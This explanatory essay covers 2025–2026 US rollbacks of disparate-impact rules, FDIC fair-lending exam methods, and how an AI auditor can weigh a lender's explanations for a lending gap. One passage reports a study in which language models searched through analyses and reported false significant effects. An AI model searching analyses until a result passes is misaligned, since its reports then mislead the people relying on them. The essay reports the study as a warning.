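On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directs all federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases a low priority. It also instructs the Attorney General to repeal or amend disparate-impact rules under Title VI, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so employees can still sue their employers under the 1991 Act.

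The Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI rules on December 10, 2025. The Education Department did the same in July 2026, as ABC News reported in *Education department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services followed on July 24 with a rule that took effect immediately, without public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

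The largest change for lenders is to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation had recognised an "effects test" based on *Griggs* and *Albemarle* since 1977. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by NCLC, a consumer group that opposes the change, prints the old and new wording. Under the old official commentary, a practice with a disparate impact could be unlawful unless it met "a legitimate business need" that the lender could not reasonably achieve as well by less disparate means. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) replaced this with a statement that the effects test does not apply under the Act. It kept an exception for neutral criteria designed or applied as proxies with the intention of favouring or disfavouring a protected group.

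The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. The CFPB adopted it although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations had already sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments are due to continue until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

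Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore predicts that the CFPB's rule change will matter most for unsecured loans, credit cards and car finance. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has had its own disparate-impact rule since 2013. It narrowed the rule in 2020, but a court blocked that version, and HUD restored the original framework in 2023, according to Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*.

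In January 2026 HUD proposed to remove the rule and leave the matter to the courts. The proposal was still pending in August, when HUD (2026) published a supplement that would also remove disparate impact from its Title VI rules and allowed another 60 days for public comment on the addition. A final repeal would not overturn *Inclusive Communities*, so private claimants could still sue. They may have to do so without federal help, because, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026), HUD had announced before the January proposal that it would not enforce disparate-impact claims.

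Some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. On December 15, 2025, New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule that covers employment, housing and home lending, among other areas. The state's announcement, *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules* (Insider NJ, 2025), describes the rule as a clarification that creates no additional liability. California's legislature has passed a bill to strengthen fair-lending enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*).

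On September 3, 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block New Jersey's disparate-impact rule. Romero (2026) summarises the complaint in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association says the rule lets claimants rely on national or census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and does not require them to show that a gap is large or statistically significant. It says that in housing and home lending, the rule also requires the business to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. This would place the burden on the business, as European law does but *Inclusive Communities* did not. The association argues that the rule violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee and conflicts with federal law.

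As a result, whether the lender must justify the $5,000 minimum can depend on the collateral. If a home secures the loan, the Fair Housing Act applies and the lender may have to prove that it needs the minimum. If the loan is unsecured, the current Regulation B doesn't require that proof, though state law might.

### The case for disparate-impact liability

Intentions are easy to hide. Duke Power openly kept Black employees in its lowest-paid department until 1965. It introduced new testing requirements on July 2 of that year, the day Title VII took effect. Courts still found no proof of discriminatory purpose. If claimants always had to prove intent, many employers who discriminated on purpose would escape liability. The majority in *Inclusive Communities* made a similar argument about disguised hostility and unconscious prejudice.

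The stronger argument, though, is that some barriers harm people and benefit nobody, whatever the motives behind them. If the lender set its minimum at $5,000 because that was a round number, 240 people lost loans that the lender could have made at a profit, and 200 of them were in B. A lender that never has to justify its minimum may never find this out. The argument applies even more to statistical models, which can produce large disparities that nobody chose.

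Supporters also argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act should be read the way the Court read the statute in *Griggs*. NCLC notes that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, wording similar to what the Court interpreted in that case, and that a Senate report shows Congress had the case in mind. Regulators read the Act this way for nearly fifty years.

### The case against it

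The most serious objection is that liability for unequal results encourages people to treat individuals differently because of race. In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave 118 firefighters examinations for promotion. The results would have left no Black candidate eligible for an immediate promotion, and the city threw them out, partly because it feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that throwing out the results discriminated against the mostly White firefighters who would have been promoted, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

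HUD extends this argument by saying that an organisation may not know its policies have unequal effects until it investigates, so the threat of liability pushes it to study outcomes by race and then perhaps use race to change them. HUD thinks this conflicts with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It adds that the racial categories in these comparisons are often arbitrary, and that the Supreme Court has read Title VI to prohibit only intentional discrimination.

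The CFPB's argument about credit is narrower. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no language about effects, whereas the Court in *Inclusive Communities* relied partly on such language in the Fair Housing Act. This is a reasonable reading of the text, and Consumer Finance Monitor says the current Supreme Court may well accept it.

The *Ricci* problem is real, but it is easiest to avoid when a good alternative exists. Lowering the minimum to $3,000 would not require the lender to look at any applicant's race, and everyone who wanted a $4,000 loan would benefit. Critics can answer that the lender would still be choosing its policy partly for its racial effect, and that a cautious company may quietly adjust its numbers because proving necessity in court is expensive. The risk of such adjustments grows when claimants can sue over small gaps or when the standard for necessity is vague, so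 it is a better reason to set clear thresholds than to abolish the test. HUD also claims that disparate-impact liability has made it hard for employers to select on merit, but it supports this by quoting the executive order and gives no figures.

### Should the measurement change with the law?

An unsecured lender's exposure under federal rules changed on July 21, 2026, without any change in its approval rates. An auditor who had reported a 20-point gap the day before would have had no statistical reason to report a different gap that day.

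The law can affect which comparison a client asks for. As with Duke Power's diploma rule, the zero gap among applicants who requested the same amount bears on disparate treatment, and the overall gap of 20 points bears on disparate impact. An auditor who reported only the figure relevant under current federal credit law would therefore report a gap of zero without having learned anything new about the lender. It is safer to report both figures and state which legal question each bears on.

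A lender can have good reasons to measure less. Audits cost money, and claimants may be able to use the results against the lender in court. If HUD is right that studying outcomes by race encourages racial balancing, the measurement can also do harm. A lender may legitimately commission a narrower audit for these reasons, and a model can carry it out as long as it states the audit's limits in its report. But if the lender asked for a full comparison and objects only after seeing the result, the change in the law is not a reason to withdraw the finding.

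Demand for measurement probably does follow liability. Two of the plaintiffs in the first Regulation B suit, BLDS and SolasAI, are private companies. BLDS provides statistical analysis to clients such as banks, and SolasAI develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). Both would presumably lose business if lenders no longer needed to test for disparate impact.

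Lenders still have reasons to look for disparities. A large unexplained gap may be the first sign of intentional discrimination, which remains illegal everywhere in the United States. The CFPB's exception for deliberate proxies also gives lenders a reason to know which of their criteria track a protected trait. A lender may apply the same policy to home-secured loans or to customers in states with stricter laws. The lender with the $5,000 minimum would also have gained $24,000 by finding out that the minimum was too high.

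## How do examiners and courts test an explanation?

A lender can give a reason that the law would accept but that is false or played no part in its decisions. The August 2025 edition of the FDIC's *IV. Fair Lending* gives American bank examiners a procedure for judging a lender's replies to evidence of disparate treatment. The procedure is based on a guide that several agencies adopted in 2009.

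The FDIC removed all references to disparate impact from its exam manual on August 29, 2025, according to *FDIC removes disparate impact from exam manual* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Its examiners would therefore not object to the $5,000 minimum loan if the lender applied it to everyone. According to *FDIC Consumer Compliance Examinations* (Pérez, 2026), the FDIC will revise the manual in stages from January 2027 and focus examinations on actual violations and harm to consumers instead of lenders' written policies.

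### Choosing files to compare

To test decisions to approve or refuse loans, examiners compare individual applications. With 480 refusals in B and 720 approvals in A, they would start with 75 to 150 of the refused files and 100 to 300 of the approved ones. They focus on applicants who were neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, because the agencies have found that discrimination is more likely among them.

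For each reason for refusal, examiners find the refused applicant from group B who came closest to meeting the requirement. The FDIC calls this person the benchmark. If the lender approved someone from group A who was no better qualified on that point, it has to explain why.

Examiners also adjust for any help that staff gave an applicant. In the FDIC's example, a lender counted one applicant's short-term overtime as income, which lowered their debt payments to 42% of income, and approved the loan. It refused another applicant at 46%, although counting overtime would have lowered that figure to 41%. Examiners count overtime for both and compare 42% with 41%. An auditor working from a spreadsheet could easily miss this, because the debt column would show 42% and 46%, making the first applicant look better qualified. The debt ratio is then a tainted variable, because it reflects the lender's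 choice of whose overtime to count.

### "We didn't know"

A lender may say its staff did not know which group an applicant belonged to. Examiners assume that staff did know if the lender records applicants' race for monitoring, if any employee met the applicant, or if an ordinary person would have guessed the applicant's group from something like a surname. The lender then has to show that it kept this information from the people who made the decision.

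This is a sensible rule for loan officers, but it is less useful when a statistical model makes the decisions. The lender can easily prove that the model never received anyone's race, but the model may still rely on a proxy for it. Even a convincing claim that race was unknown would rule out only one cause of the 20-point gap.

### The consistency test

The lender may instead reply that two applicants differed, but it has to name a specific difference important enough to justify the different results. Examiners then check whether the lender treated that factor the same way in both groups. The explanation fails if a similar applicant from A had the same defect and got the loan, or if a similar applicant from B had the same strength and did not. If examiners find no such case, they still ask the lender to document that it used the factor consistently.

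The evidence they ask for depends on the explanation:

- **An existing customer:** The lender shows that being a customer also helped some applicants in B, or that not being one counted against applicants in A.
- **A loan that investors won't buy:** The lender produces the text of the investors' rule, and examiners look for loans it approved despite the same problem.
- **A change of rules:** The lender shows that it treated both groups alike in each period. The rule change in July would pass, since the lender approved 80% of each group before it and 40% afterwards.
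- **A stricter branch:** The lender shows that one branch was strict with both groups and the other lenient with both, and that B made up a similar share of applicants at each.

In the branch example, if B's share of applicants is the same at both branches, a difference in strictness can explain why two particular people got different answers, but it cannot produce a gap between the groups. If most of B's applicants went to the strict branch, strictness could produce the whole gap, and the auditor would have to ask why the lender was stricter there.

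Examiners use the same test for neighbourhoods. If a lender says it avoids an area because many houses there are vacant, examiners check whether it lends in mostly White areas with as many vacant houses.

### Two loan files

Here are two invented files from the lending case:

| | Refused applicant from B | Approved applicant from A |
|---|---|---|
| Amount requested | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 31% | 33% |
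| Missed payments in the past two years | 0 | 1 |
| Time in current job | 14 months | 11 months |

The lender says it refused the applicant from B because its policy requires 24 months in the current job. The policy exists, the file confirms that this applicant had only 14 months, and a lender can reasonably care about job stability. But the applicant from A had been in their job for only 11 months, so the lender's reason cannot explain why it treated the two differently.

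The lender now adds that the applicant from A had been a customer for nine years. This could be true and relevant, so the auditor tests it the same way. If the lender refused three long-standing customers in B who also fell short of 24 months, the new explanation fails too. If it waived the rule for two of the three and refused newcomers from A with short job histories, the explanation is much stronger. Examiners record every reply, with its date and the name of the person who gave it, partly because changing explanations can be a sign of pretext.

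One pair of files does not establish a pattern, and examiners who find some evidence of violations enlarge their sample. A model with all 2,000 records can run the comparison on every applicant. Suppose 60 applicants in A and 80 in B met every requirement except the 24 months of job history. The lender waived that rule for 30 of the 60 in A but only 10 of the 80 in B, so it refused 30 people in A and 70 in B over their job histories. Those 40 additional refusals in B account for 4 of the 20 percentage points of disparity.

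The lender could truthfully say that short job histories account for 4 points. But if it had waived the rule for half of each group, it would have refused 30 people in A and 40 in B, a difference of 1 point. The other 3 points come from how staff used their power to waive the rule, so the auditor should keep the finding for those points even if the lender can justify the rule.

### When consistency cannot be tested

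Sometimes there is no second file to compare. A lender might refuse someone whose only income is a contract that ends in two months, and have no other applicant in that position. Examiners look favourably on such an explanation, even without examples of consistent use, if it meets four conditions:

1. Documents confirm that the factor was present in, or absent from, the applications as the lender claims.
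2. A prudent lender would consider the factor, and doing so fits this lender's own policies.
3. The examiners' review found no sign that the lender applies the factor selectively by group.
4. The lender's account of the application is generally consistent and reasonable.

The lender has to prove that the fact is real, but not that it would have treated someone from group A the same way. If examiners required the second proof, a lender could not defend any sufficiently unusual decision, however sensible, and an honest lender would have good reason to avoid using judgement.

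These conditions suit explanations of a single decision but are much less suitable for a gap of 200 approvals, because a factor that caused so many refusals must appear in many files. If the lender says it has no comparable cases for such a factor, something is wrong with either the explanation or the records.

Examiners treat "close calls" similarly. They accept that two underwriters may weigh strengths and weaknesses differently, but not that identical applicants should get different answers. They also accept that a lender may do a favour for an unqualified applicant who is related to an important customer. Such favours are legal if the lender does not hand them out by race, but they could still widen a gap if most of the lender's important customers belong to A.

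The FDIC tells examiners to be sceptical when a lender justifies a decision by a "gut feeling" about an applicant, since the feeling may come from a stereotype. Before deciding whether to accept the explanation, examiners ask what specific event or fact caused the feeling, because lenders can often name one. If it is credible that the lender considered that fact, and did not apply it selectively, examiners find no discrimination.

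This helps with the loan officers' ratings. An auditor who is told only that the officer rated an applicant lower has nothing to check, but if the stated reason is that she gave two different figures for her rent, the auditor can look that up and compare her rating with those of people in A who did the same.

### Errors and random inconsistency

If the lender blames a particular mistake, such as a miscalculated income, examiners check whether the facts support that explanation. If it says there must have been some mistake but cannot identify one, it must show that discrimination would be inconsistent with its usual conduct. Examiners are more lenient when an employee misunderstood a rule. They ask for affected applications from both groups, but if there are none, they accept a reasonable misunderstanding.

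A genuine error may clear the lender of discrimination, but it does not make the refusal correct. The auditor should still report the affected applicants so that the lender can reconsider them.

A lender may also say that its staff treat all applicants inconsistently, and that the examiners happened to pick files that make this look like discrimination. Examiners then ask for examples of applicants from group B who got the favourable treatment and applicants from group A who did not, all in similar circumstances to those in the original comparison. They do not accept the claim without such examples. They find no violation if similar applicants in both groups got the favourable treatment about as often and to about the same degree.

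Random inconsistency could explain the two loan files above, but not the 20-point lending gap, which is far too large to be chance.

### Prices and "cost factors"

The same tests apply to loan prices. Risk and cost are legitimate reasons to charge more, but examiners do not accept a general reference to "cost factors". The lender has to identify specific differences between the borrowers in A with the lowest rates and those in B with the highest, and the differences must be large enough to justify the prices. Examiners remove the loans that the lender can explain with legitimate, verifiable factors, then compare the averages again.

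For example, 100 borrowers in A pay an average of 9% interest and 100 in B pay 10%. The lender shows that 20 of the loans in B, with an average rate of 12%, required an expensive outside valuation. The other 80 average 9.5%, so half the gap remains.

This step can mislead an auditor who follows it too literally. Removing B's most expensive loans would shrink the gap no matter why they were expensive. The auditor should instead remove every loan in both groups that needed an outside valuation, including any with low rates.

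### Reasons the lender actually used

Examiners sometimes notice a weakness in a refused applicant's file that the lender never mentioned. The FDIC warns them not to conclude from this that no discrimination occurred, unless it is clear that the lender based its refusal on that weakness at the time. This rule is especially important when the auditor is a language model, which can produce a plausible reason for almost any refusal. If the model suggests a reason and the lender agrees, the agreement adds very little evidence. The model would do better to ask an open question and compare the answer with notes written before the audit.

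### When a variable is missing

Examiners can review more files when they need to, but parties in court often argue over a statistical analysis that omits something relevant. According to Economists Incorporated's *Applied Econometrics*, every regression omits some variable, so the question is whether the omission seriously biases the result.

The leading American decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986). Black employees of North Carolina's Agricultural Extension Service had sued over racial discrimination, including in pay, and the federal government took their side. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Petitioners* (1985) traced current pay gaps between people in the same jobs to the state's pre-1965 policy of paying Black employees less. One regression showed that in 1974 Black employees earned $331 a year less than White employees with the same job title,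 education and length of service. The lower courts rejected the regressions for leaving out other influences on pay, such as differences between counties.

The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake. An analysis that accounts for the major factors can be evidence of discrimination, and a missing variable normally affects how much weight the analysis deserves, not whether a court may consider it. The Court also criticised the employer for pointing out that many factors affect pay without trying to show that accounting for them eliminated the racial gap.

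In *Palmer v. Shultz* (1987), about women in the US Foreign Service, an appeals court held that an employer usually needs evidence that a factor missing from the analysis can explain the disparity. The court added that a factor might occasionally be so obviously relevant that the employer need only point out its absence. In *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* (1988), another appeals court similarly required the employer to show that the missing factors would weaken the disparity.

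A party can therefore defeat a regression most easily when it omits a factor central to the decision. *Bazemore* recognised in a footnote that some regressions may be too incomplete to be relevant, but most courts largely ignored this, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Supreme Court Again Strikes Down a Regression Model*. The objection succeeded in a more recent case about the US Naval Academy, in which Students for Fair Admissions, the group that sued Harvard, used a regression to estimate the effect of race on admissions. The court found that the model left out many factors the Academy considered, according to *Litigating the Impact of Race* (Gurrea, Dutra and Schwartz, 2025). That account is not neutral, because Gurrea had made the same criticism in the case, but it rightly points out that non-statistical evidence can reveal which relevant variables a model lacks.

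A lender that only mentions its fraud alerts is much like the employer in *Bazemore*. Under the Court's reasoning, the lender should show how common alerts were in each group and how much they lowered the chance of approval. Until it does, the auditor can only do a bounding analysis.

The auditor's evidence also has a weakness, because the auditor did not adjust the original 20-point gap for anything, not even debts or repayment history. The auditor should adjust for the major factors in the records before expecting the lender to prove that a more obscure one matters.

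### Corroboration in financial audits

Financial auditors face a similar problem when a company's figures differ from what they expected and its managers offer a reason. Under International Standard on Auditing 520, they must ask management about the difference and also obtain evidence relevant to the answer. Under AS 1105, the US standard on audit evidence for listed companies, questioning a company's staff is likewise not sufficient evidence by itself. If a manager says profits fell because a supplier raised its prices, the auditor checks the supplier's invoices.

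Auditors can apply this rule without suspecting managers of lying, because a sincere explanation can still be wrong. The source of the supporting evidence matters. A spreadsheet the manager prepared yesterday to show the price rise is mostly the same claim in another format, while an invoice the supplier sent in March is separate evidence.

The corresponding evidence for the lender's explanations would be the dated notice of the July rule change or the totals from the fraud system. But corroborated facts alone do not excuse a gap. The two loan files corroborated the 14 months in the job, but the explanation failed the consistency test.

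### Auditing without an examiner's powers

A model with access to the loan records can carry out much of this procedure. It can test a factor for consistency across every application, request the text of a policy, check whether the policy predates the decisions, and record every reply. It may do this better than examiners who have time to read only a few hundred files.

The model has more difficulty when the answer is not in the records. If a lender's explanation depends on what an applicant did or wanted, examiners can seek permission to contact the applicant. They can also interview housing counsellors and mortgage brokers, or use testers who pose as similar applicants of different races. For example, if the lender says that B's applicants asked for unsecured loans, an examiner could call some of them. The model can only read what staff wrote down, and staff who steered applicants may have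 recorded their own recommendation as the applicant's request. The model should report that it could not confirm the explanation, and recommend that someone contact a sample of applicants.

Examiners also check the data. Before relying on a lender's own review, they ask to see 10% of the files it covered, up to 50 for each group. In the lending case that would be 50 files from A and 50 from B. A random sample of 50 would include at least one error about 92% of the time if 5% of a group's records were wrong, but only about 40% of the time if 1% were wrong. A model can make the same check if the lender gives it the original applications, but it may be unable to verify that those documents are complete or genuine.

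Examiners also have authority that a model lacks. They can tell a lender that their agency may conclude the lender broke the law unless it has a legitimate explanation, and the agency can refer violations to the Justice Department. When a model is doing the audit, a lender that dislikes the questions can stop answering.

Some lenders still have a practical reason to answer. Examiners can skip work that a lender has already done reliably. Two of the conditions are that the reviewer sought explanations from the people who made the decisions and that legitimate, persuasive facts or reasoning supported those explanations. If a model drops findings on a manager's confident assertion alone, the lender's review will fail the second condition, and examiners will have to do that part of the work themselves.

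## How much weight does the principal's own word carry?

In its fourth reply, the lender said that the 20-point gap is explained by fraud-system alerts that the auditor cannot see. Bank examiners sometimes accept a factor that they cannot test for consistency, but only if documents confirm the underlying facts. The auditor has no documents, only a sentence from the party under audit. That sentence is still evidence, and the auditor can use Bayes' rule to work out how much weight to give it.

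### The arithmetic of an unchecked reply

Call the lender innocent if some legitimate factor outside the auditor's records accounts for the gap, and guilty if none does. (A "guilty" lender may be sincere and simply mistaken.) Suppose that, after seeing the gap, the auditor thinks these equally likely, so the odds of innocence are 1 to 1. Bayes' rule updates the odds like this:

odds after the reply = odds before × P(reply | innocent) / P(reply | guilty)

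A reply like the one about fraud alerts is weak evidence if guilty lenders would offer it almost as often as innocent ones. If 95% of innocent lenders and 80% of guilty ones would offer it, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Starting from even odds, the reply raises the probability of innocence from 50% to only about 54%.

The auditor now asks the fraud team for totals, which show alerts on 200 applicants in A and 700 in B. In both groups the lender refused 60% of applicants with an alert and 20% of those without one. This gives refusal rates of 28% and 48%, which match the real ones. If innocent lenders pass such a check 90% of the time and guilty lenders pass it 10% of the time, the odds of innocence rise by a factor of nine, to 10.7 to 1, or a chance of about 91%. If the totals had shown alerts on only 300 applicants in B, alerts would have accounted for 4 of the 20 percentage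 points between the groups, and the lender would have failed the check.

The starting odds matter a great deal, but the reply adds little whatever they are:

| Chance of innocence before the reply | After the reply | After a passed check | After a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 73% | 3% |
| 50% | 54% | 91% | 12% |
| 80% | 83% | 98% | 35% |

All of these rates are invented, and the real ones would be hard to measure. The calculation also treats an explanation as wholly right or wholly wrong, when many are partly right. And it assumes that guilty lenders who give the reply are no more likely to pass the check than other guilty lenders, which would be false if some of them prepared misleading totals before they replied. If half of the guilty lenders who gave the reply could pass, a passed check would raise the chance of innocence to only 68%.

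A more specific reply deserves more weight, even before anyone checks it. A guilty lender can mention "fraud alerts" with little risk, but claiming that 700 of B's applicants had alerts is risky when it knows the auditor can ask the fraud team. If only 20% of guilty lenders would make such a specific claim, compared with 95% of innocent ones, the claim alone raises the chance of innocence to 83%. So when a reply is vague, the model should ask for a number.

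### What silence and selection reveal

With the same invented rates, 5% of innocent lenders and 20% of guilty ones would not offer an explanation. A lender that stays silent therefore has a 20% chance of being innocent. Silence lowers that estimate by 30 points, while an explanation raises it by only 4, because the auditor expected an explanation.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom took this reasoning further in separate papers in 1981. They considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it at no cost. The seller may keep quiet but cannot forge the proof. In the lender's case, suppose its fraud totals could account for 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 points of the gap, all equally likely. A lender whose totals account for 20 points will release them. The auditor then knows that a silent lender's totals account for at most 15 points, and 7.5 on average. A lender with 15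 points is better off releasing its totals than letting the auditor assume 7.5. Once it does, the average among silent lenders falls to 5, so the lender with 10 points also releases its totals, and then the lender with 5, until only a lender whose totals account for none of the gap has no reason to release them.

The argument fails if disclosure would hurt the lender or if the lender may not have the totals. A lender can have good reasons to keep its fraud system secret. Criminals could use the rules to avoid detection, and American banks are not allowed to reveal that they have reported someone to the government for suspicious activity. But neither reason usually applies to the number of alerts in each group. If the lender won't release even that, the auditor should ask why before reading much into the refusal.

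A lender that offers an explanation still chooses which facts to mention. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) models a sender who knows many variables and a receiver who initially knows of none of them. The sender proposes a causal story using only some of them. A naive receiver accepts any story consistent with the data on those variables. A sophisticated receiver accepts the claimed cause only if the data rule out every other possibility.

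Neither rule would suit an auditor. The approval table fits free choice and steering equally well, so an auditor following the naive rule would accept the lender's account of the loan products without asking whether staff had steered B's applicants. An auditor following the sophisticated rule would reject that account even if it were true. Unlike the receiver in the model, an auditor can ask for a variable that the lender left out, such as the loan each applicant first requested.

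### Persuasion with data the auditor already has

Sometimes a principal adds no facts and only offers a new way to read the existing ones. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study this kind of persuasion in *Using Models to Persuade*. They assume that people find an account more convincing the better it explains past data, given their prior beliefs.

In an invented example, an auditor starts out thinking it equally likely that a lender's staff treat two groups alike or that they don't. A 20-point gap would appear 5% of the time if staff treat the groups alike and 60% of the time if they don't, so after seeing the gap the auditor is 92% sure of unequal treatment. The lender then says that fraud surged among group B's applicants this year, which made a gap of this size 90% likely however staff behaved. This account fits the data much better than the auditor's, which gave the gap an average probability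 of only 32.5%. An auditor who adopts the lender's account goes back to 50%, because it makes the gap equally likely whether or not staff treat the groups alike.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe this trade-off. An account that fits the data very well leaves people close to where they started, since it makes the data unsurprising. This limits a persuader who wants to change minds, but the lender only wants the auditor to stop drawing a conclusion from the gap. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that a wrong account often beats the true one because it fits better, and that competition between persuaders tends to reduce how much the data change people's beliefs. Inviting a consumer group to argue with the lender might therefore give the auditor two well-fitting accounts without improving its estimate.

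In the example, the auditor mistakenly judged the lender's account only by how well it explained the gap. The auditor should also have asked how likely a surge of fraud was in the first place. If the chance was 10% before anyone saw the gap, it is now 24%, and the probability of unequal treatment falls from 92% to 82% instead of to 50%. The lender could raise that 24% considerably by producing a fraud report from the spring.

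In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, persuaders do even better when they can send different people different private messages. A lender might tell its AI auditor that fraud explains the gap and tell its investors that fraud is low. An auditor with access to both statements can compare them.

A persuader who must interpret news in advance has a harder time tailoring the interpretation to it. *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) considers a decision-maker who accepts an interpretation of upcoming news only if it predicts each kind of news as often as it really occurs. But the paper finds that both the persuader and the decision-maker can gain when the persuader is free to fit the interpretation to the news, so an auditor shouldn't refuse to hear an explanation just because it came late.

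### Explanations found after the result

A late explanation should carry less weight if the lender searched for it. Suppose a guilty lender tests one factor after another until something passes the auditor's check. Each useless factor has a 10% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of *m* independent factors passes is 1 − 0.9^*m*. With ten factors, this is 65%. An innocent lender that tests its real explanation and nine useless ones would pass 96% of the time. The auditor, who sees only the factor that passed, should therefore put the chance of innocence at 64% rather than 91%. With fifty factors, it would be 54%, the same as before the check.

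*The Certainty Bound* (2026) proves a general version of this for scientific research. If researchers can try unlimited analyses and never publish a failure, a significant result does not change the probability that the hypothesis is true.

Language models can produce this problem without any input from a lender. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, built experiments from real databases, such as Amazon customers' review histories. They randomly assigned people to an imaginary treatment that had no effect, so every significant result was a false positive. Eleven language models each analysed 240 of these experiments. A model had ten rounds to choose what to adjust for, look at the estimated effect and its statistical significance, and try again. It then told a product team whether the effect was significant.

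The models reported a false effect in 11.1% of the experiments, about double the 5% the test is supposed to allow. Their first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results, were wrong 7.5% of the time. By that comparison, searching raised the error rate by about half.

He and colleagues then divided each experiment into batches and made the models fix the analysis of each batch before seeing its results. False positives fell to 6.8%. The models' proposals had not become more careful, because when the researchers ran the same proposals on the complete data and picked the most significant result, the rate went back up to between 8.8% and 12.1%, depending on the model.

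These were randomised experiments, in which adjusting for facts recorded beforehand does not bias the result, so the search could only exploit chance. In a disparity audit, each new factor also changes which people the auditor compares. A lender, or a model helping it, can therefore exploit mediators, colliders and tainted variables as well as chance, and the damage could be much greater.

Passing the usual statistical tests offers little reassurance. *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (2026) shows how an analyst can search for an extra variable that reverses the direction of an estimated effect, with both the new estimate and the added variable statistically significant. The resulting regression can also pass the standard tests of whether groups of variables belong in it.

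Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, argues that whether searching weakens a result depends on how one understands a statistical test. Under what Rubin calls the formal inference approach, only the stated error rate of the reported test matters, and comparing it with the higher rate for the whole search is inappropriate. This may be a reasonable way to interpret a single test, but it doesn't help an auditor judge how probable the lender's explanation is, because that depends on how easily the lender could have found a wrong one.

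The auditor can adapt the method that He and colleagues used. The lender writes down its factor, how it measures the factor, and how much of the gap should disappear after adjusting for it. The auditor then runs the comparison on later applications. With 500 new applicants in each group, the sampling error on the gap would be about three points, small enough to tell a gap of 20 points from one of zero. Testing on new applications protects against coincidences, but a proxy for group membership would pass again, since it predicts decisions just as well in new data.

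### When the insider is right

The lender has a good answer to much of this. It runs the fraud system, and the auditor may not have known that one existed. Nobody explains a gap before hearing about it, so even true explanations nearly always come after the result. In the July rule change example, the lender's explanation was completely correct, although it came late and served the lender's interests.

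In the Boston mortgage study, the facts that lenders complained were missing accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. An auditor who dismissed the lenders' objection as self-interested would have overstated the problem about threefold. But a third of the gap remained even with those facts included, and an auditor who accepted the objection in full would have missed it.

Results like this are a reason to think from the start that a legitimate factor is more likely to explain much of a raw gap, especially when the auditor hasn't yet adjusted for anything. But that confidence comes from experience with other gaps, not from the lender's reply. An auditor who relies on it should say so in the report, so readers can judge whether the other cases were similar.

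The discount for a late explanation should also depend on how the lender found it. The discount should be smaller if the fraud team had already complained in March about a surge of alerts among B's applicants than if an analyst found the explanation by trying thirty variables the night after the finding arrived. The auditor can ask who proposed the explanation, when they first noticed it, and what else the lender tried. It also helps to ask whether the person replying has direct knowledge, because a compliance manager who writes "it's the fraud alerts" may only be passing on a colleague's guess.

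### What a principal can decide

None of this allows the model to disobey the lender. A principal has authority over an audit's scope, who reads the report and which standard the auditor applies, but not over how many alerts there were in B. The model should treat the principal's statements about such facts as testimony, often from the best witness available. Neither the lender nor the model can settle whether the alerts caused the gap, or whether the gap is lawful, by asserting an answer.

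| The lender writes | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| "Look at approvals, not interest rates." | Follow the instruction and state the limit in the report. |
| "Send the report only to our lawyers." | Follow the instruction. |
| "Use the four-fifths rule." | Apply the rule and name it. |
| "Alerts were more common in B." | Report this as the lender's statement and ask for totals. |
| "The alerts caused the gap." | Test the claim, or say that nobody has tested it. |
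| "The gap is legal." | Report this as the lender's position and recommend legal review. |

The four-fifths rule comes from US employment guidelines, which generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. B's approval rate is 72% of A's, so the lender would fail. The lender may then ask for another standard. The model can apply it, but should report both results if the lender changed the standard after seeing the first result.

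Some messages combine an instruction with a claim of fact, such as "Treat the fraud alerts as the explanation and finish the report." A principal may tell a model to work from an assumption, and the model can then write, "Assuming, as the lender instructed, that fraud alerts account for the gap, the remaining difference is zero." It should not drop the opening clause, because the sentence would then present the lender's assumption as the auditor's conclusion.

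The model, like the lender, needs evidence for its claims, including when it tells the lender that loan officers caused the gap or that the gap breaks the law.

### Developers' rules on trusting principals

Companies that train models also publish rules on how far to trust a principal. Anthropic released a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. The legal publication Lawfare notes that it ranks principals, with Anthropic first, then operators (businesses that build products with the model), then users, and that it favours practical judgement over rigid rules.

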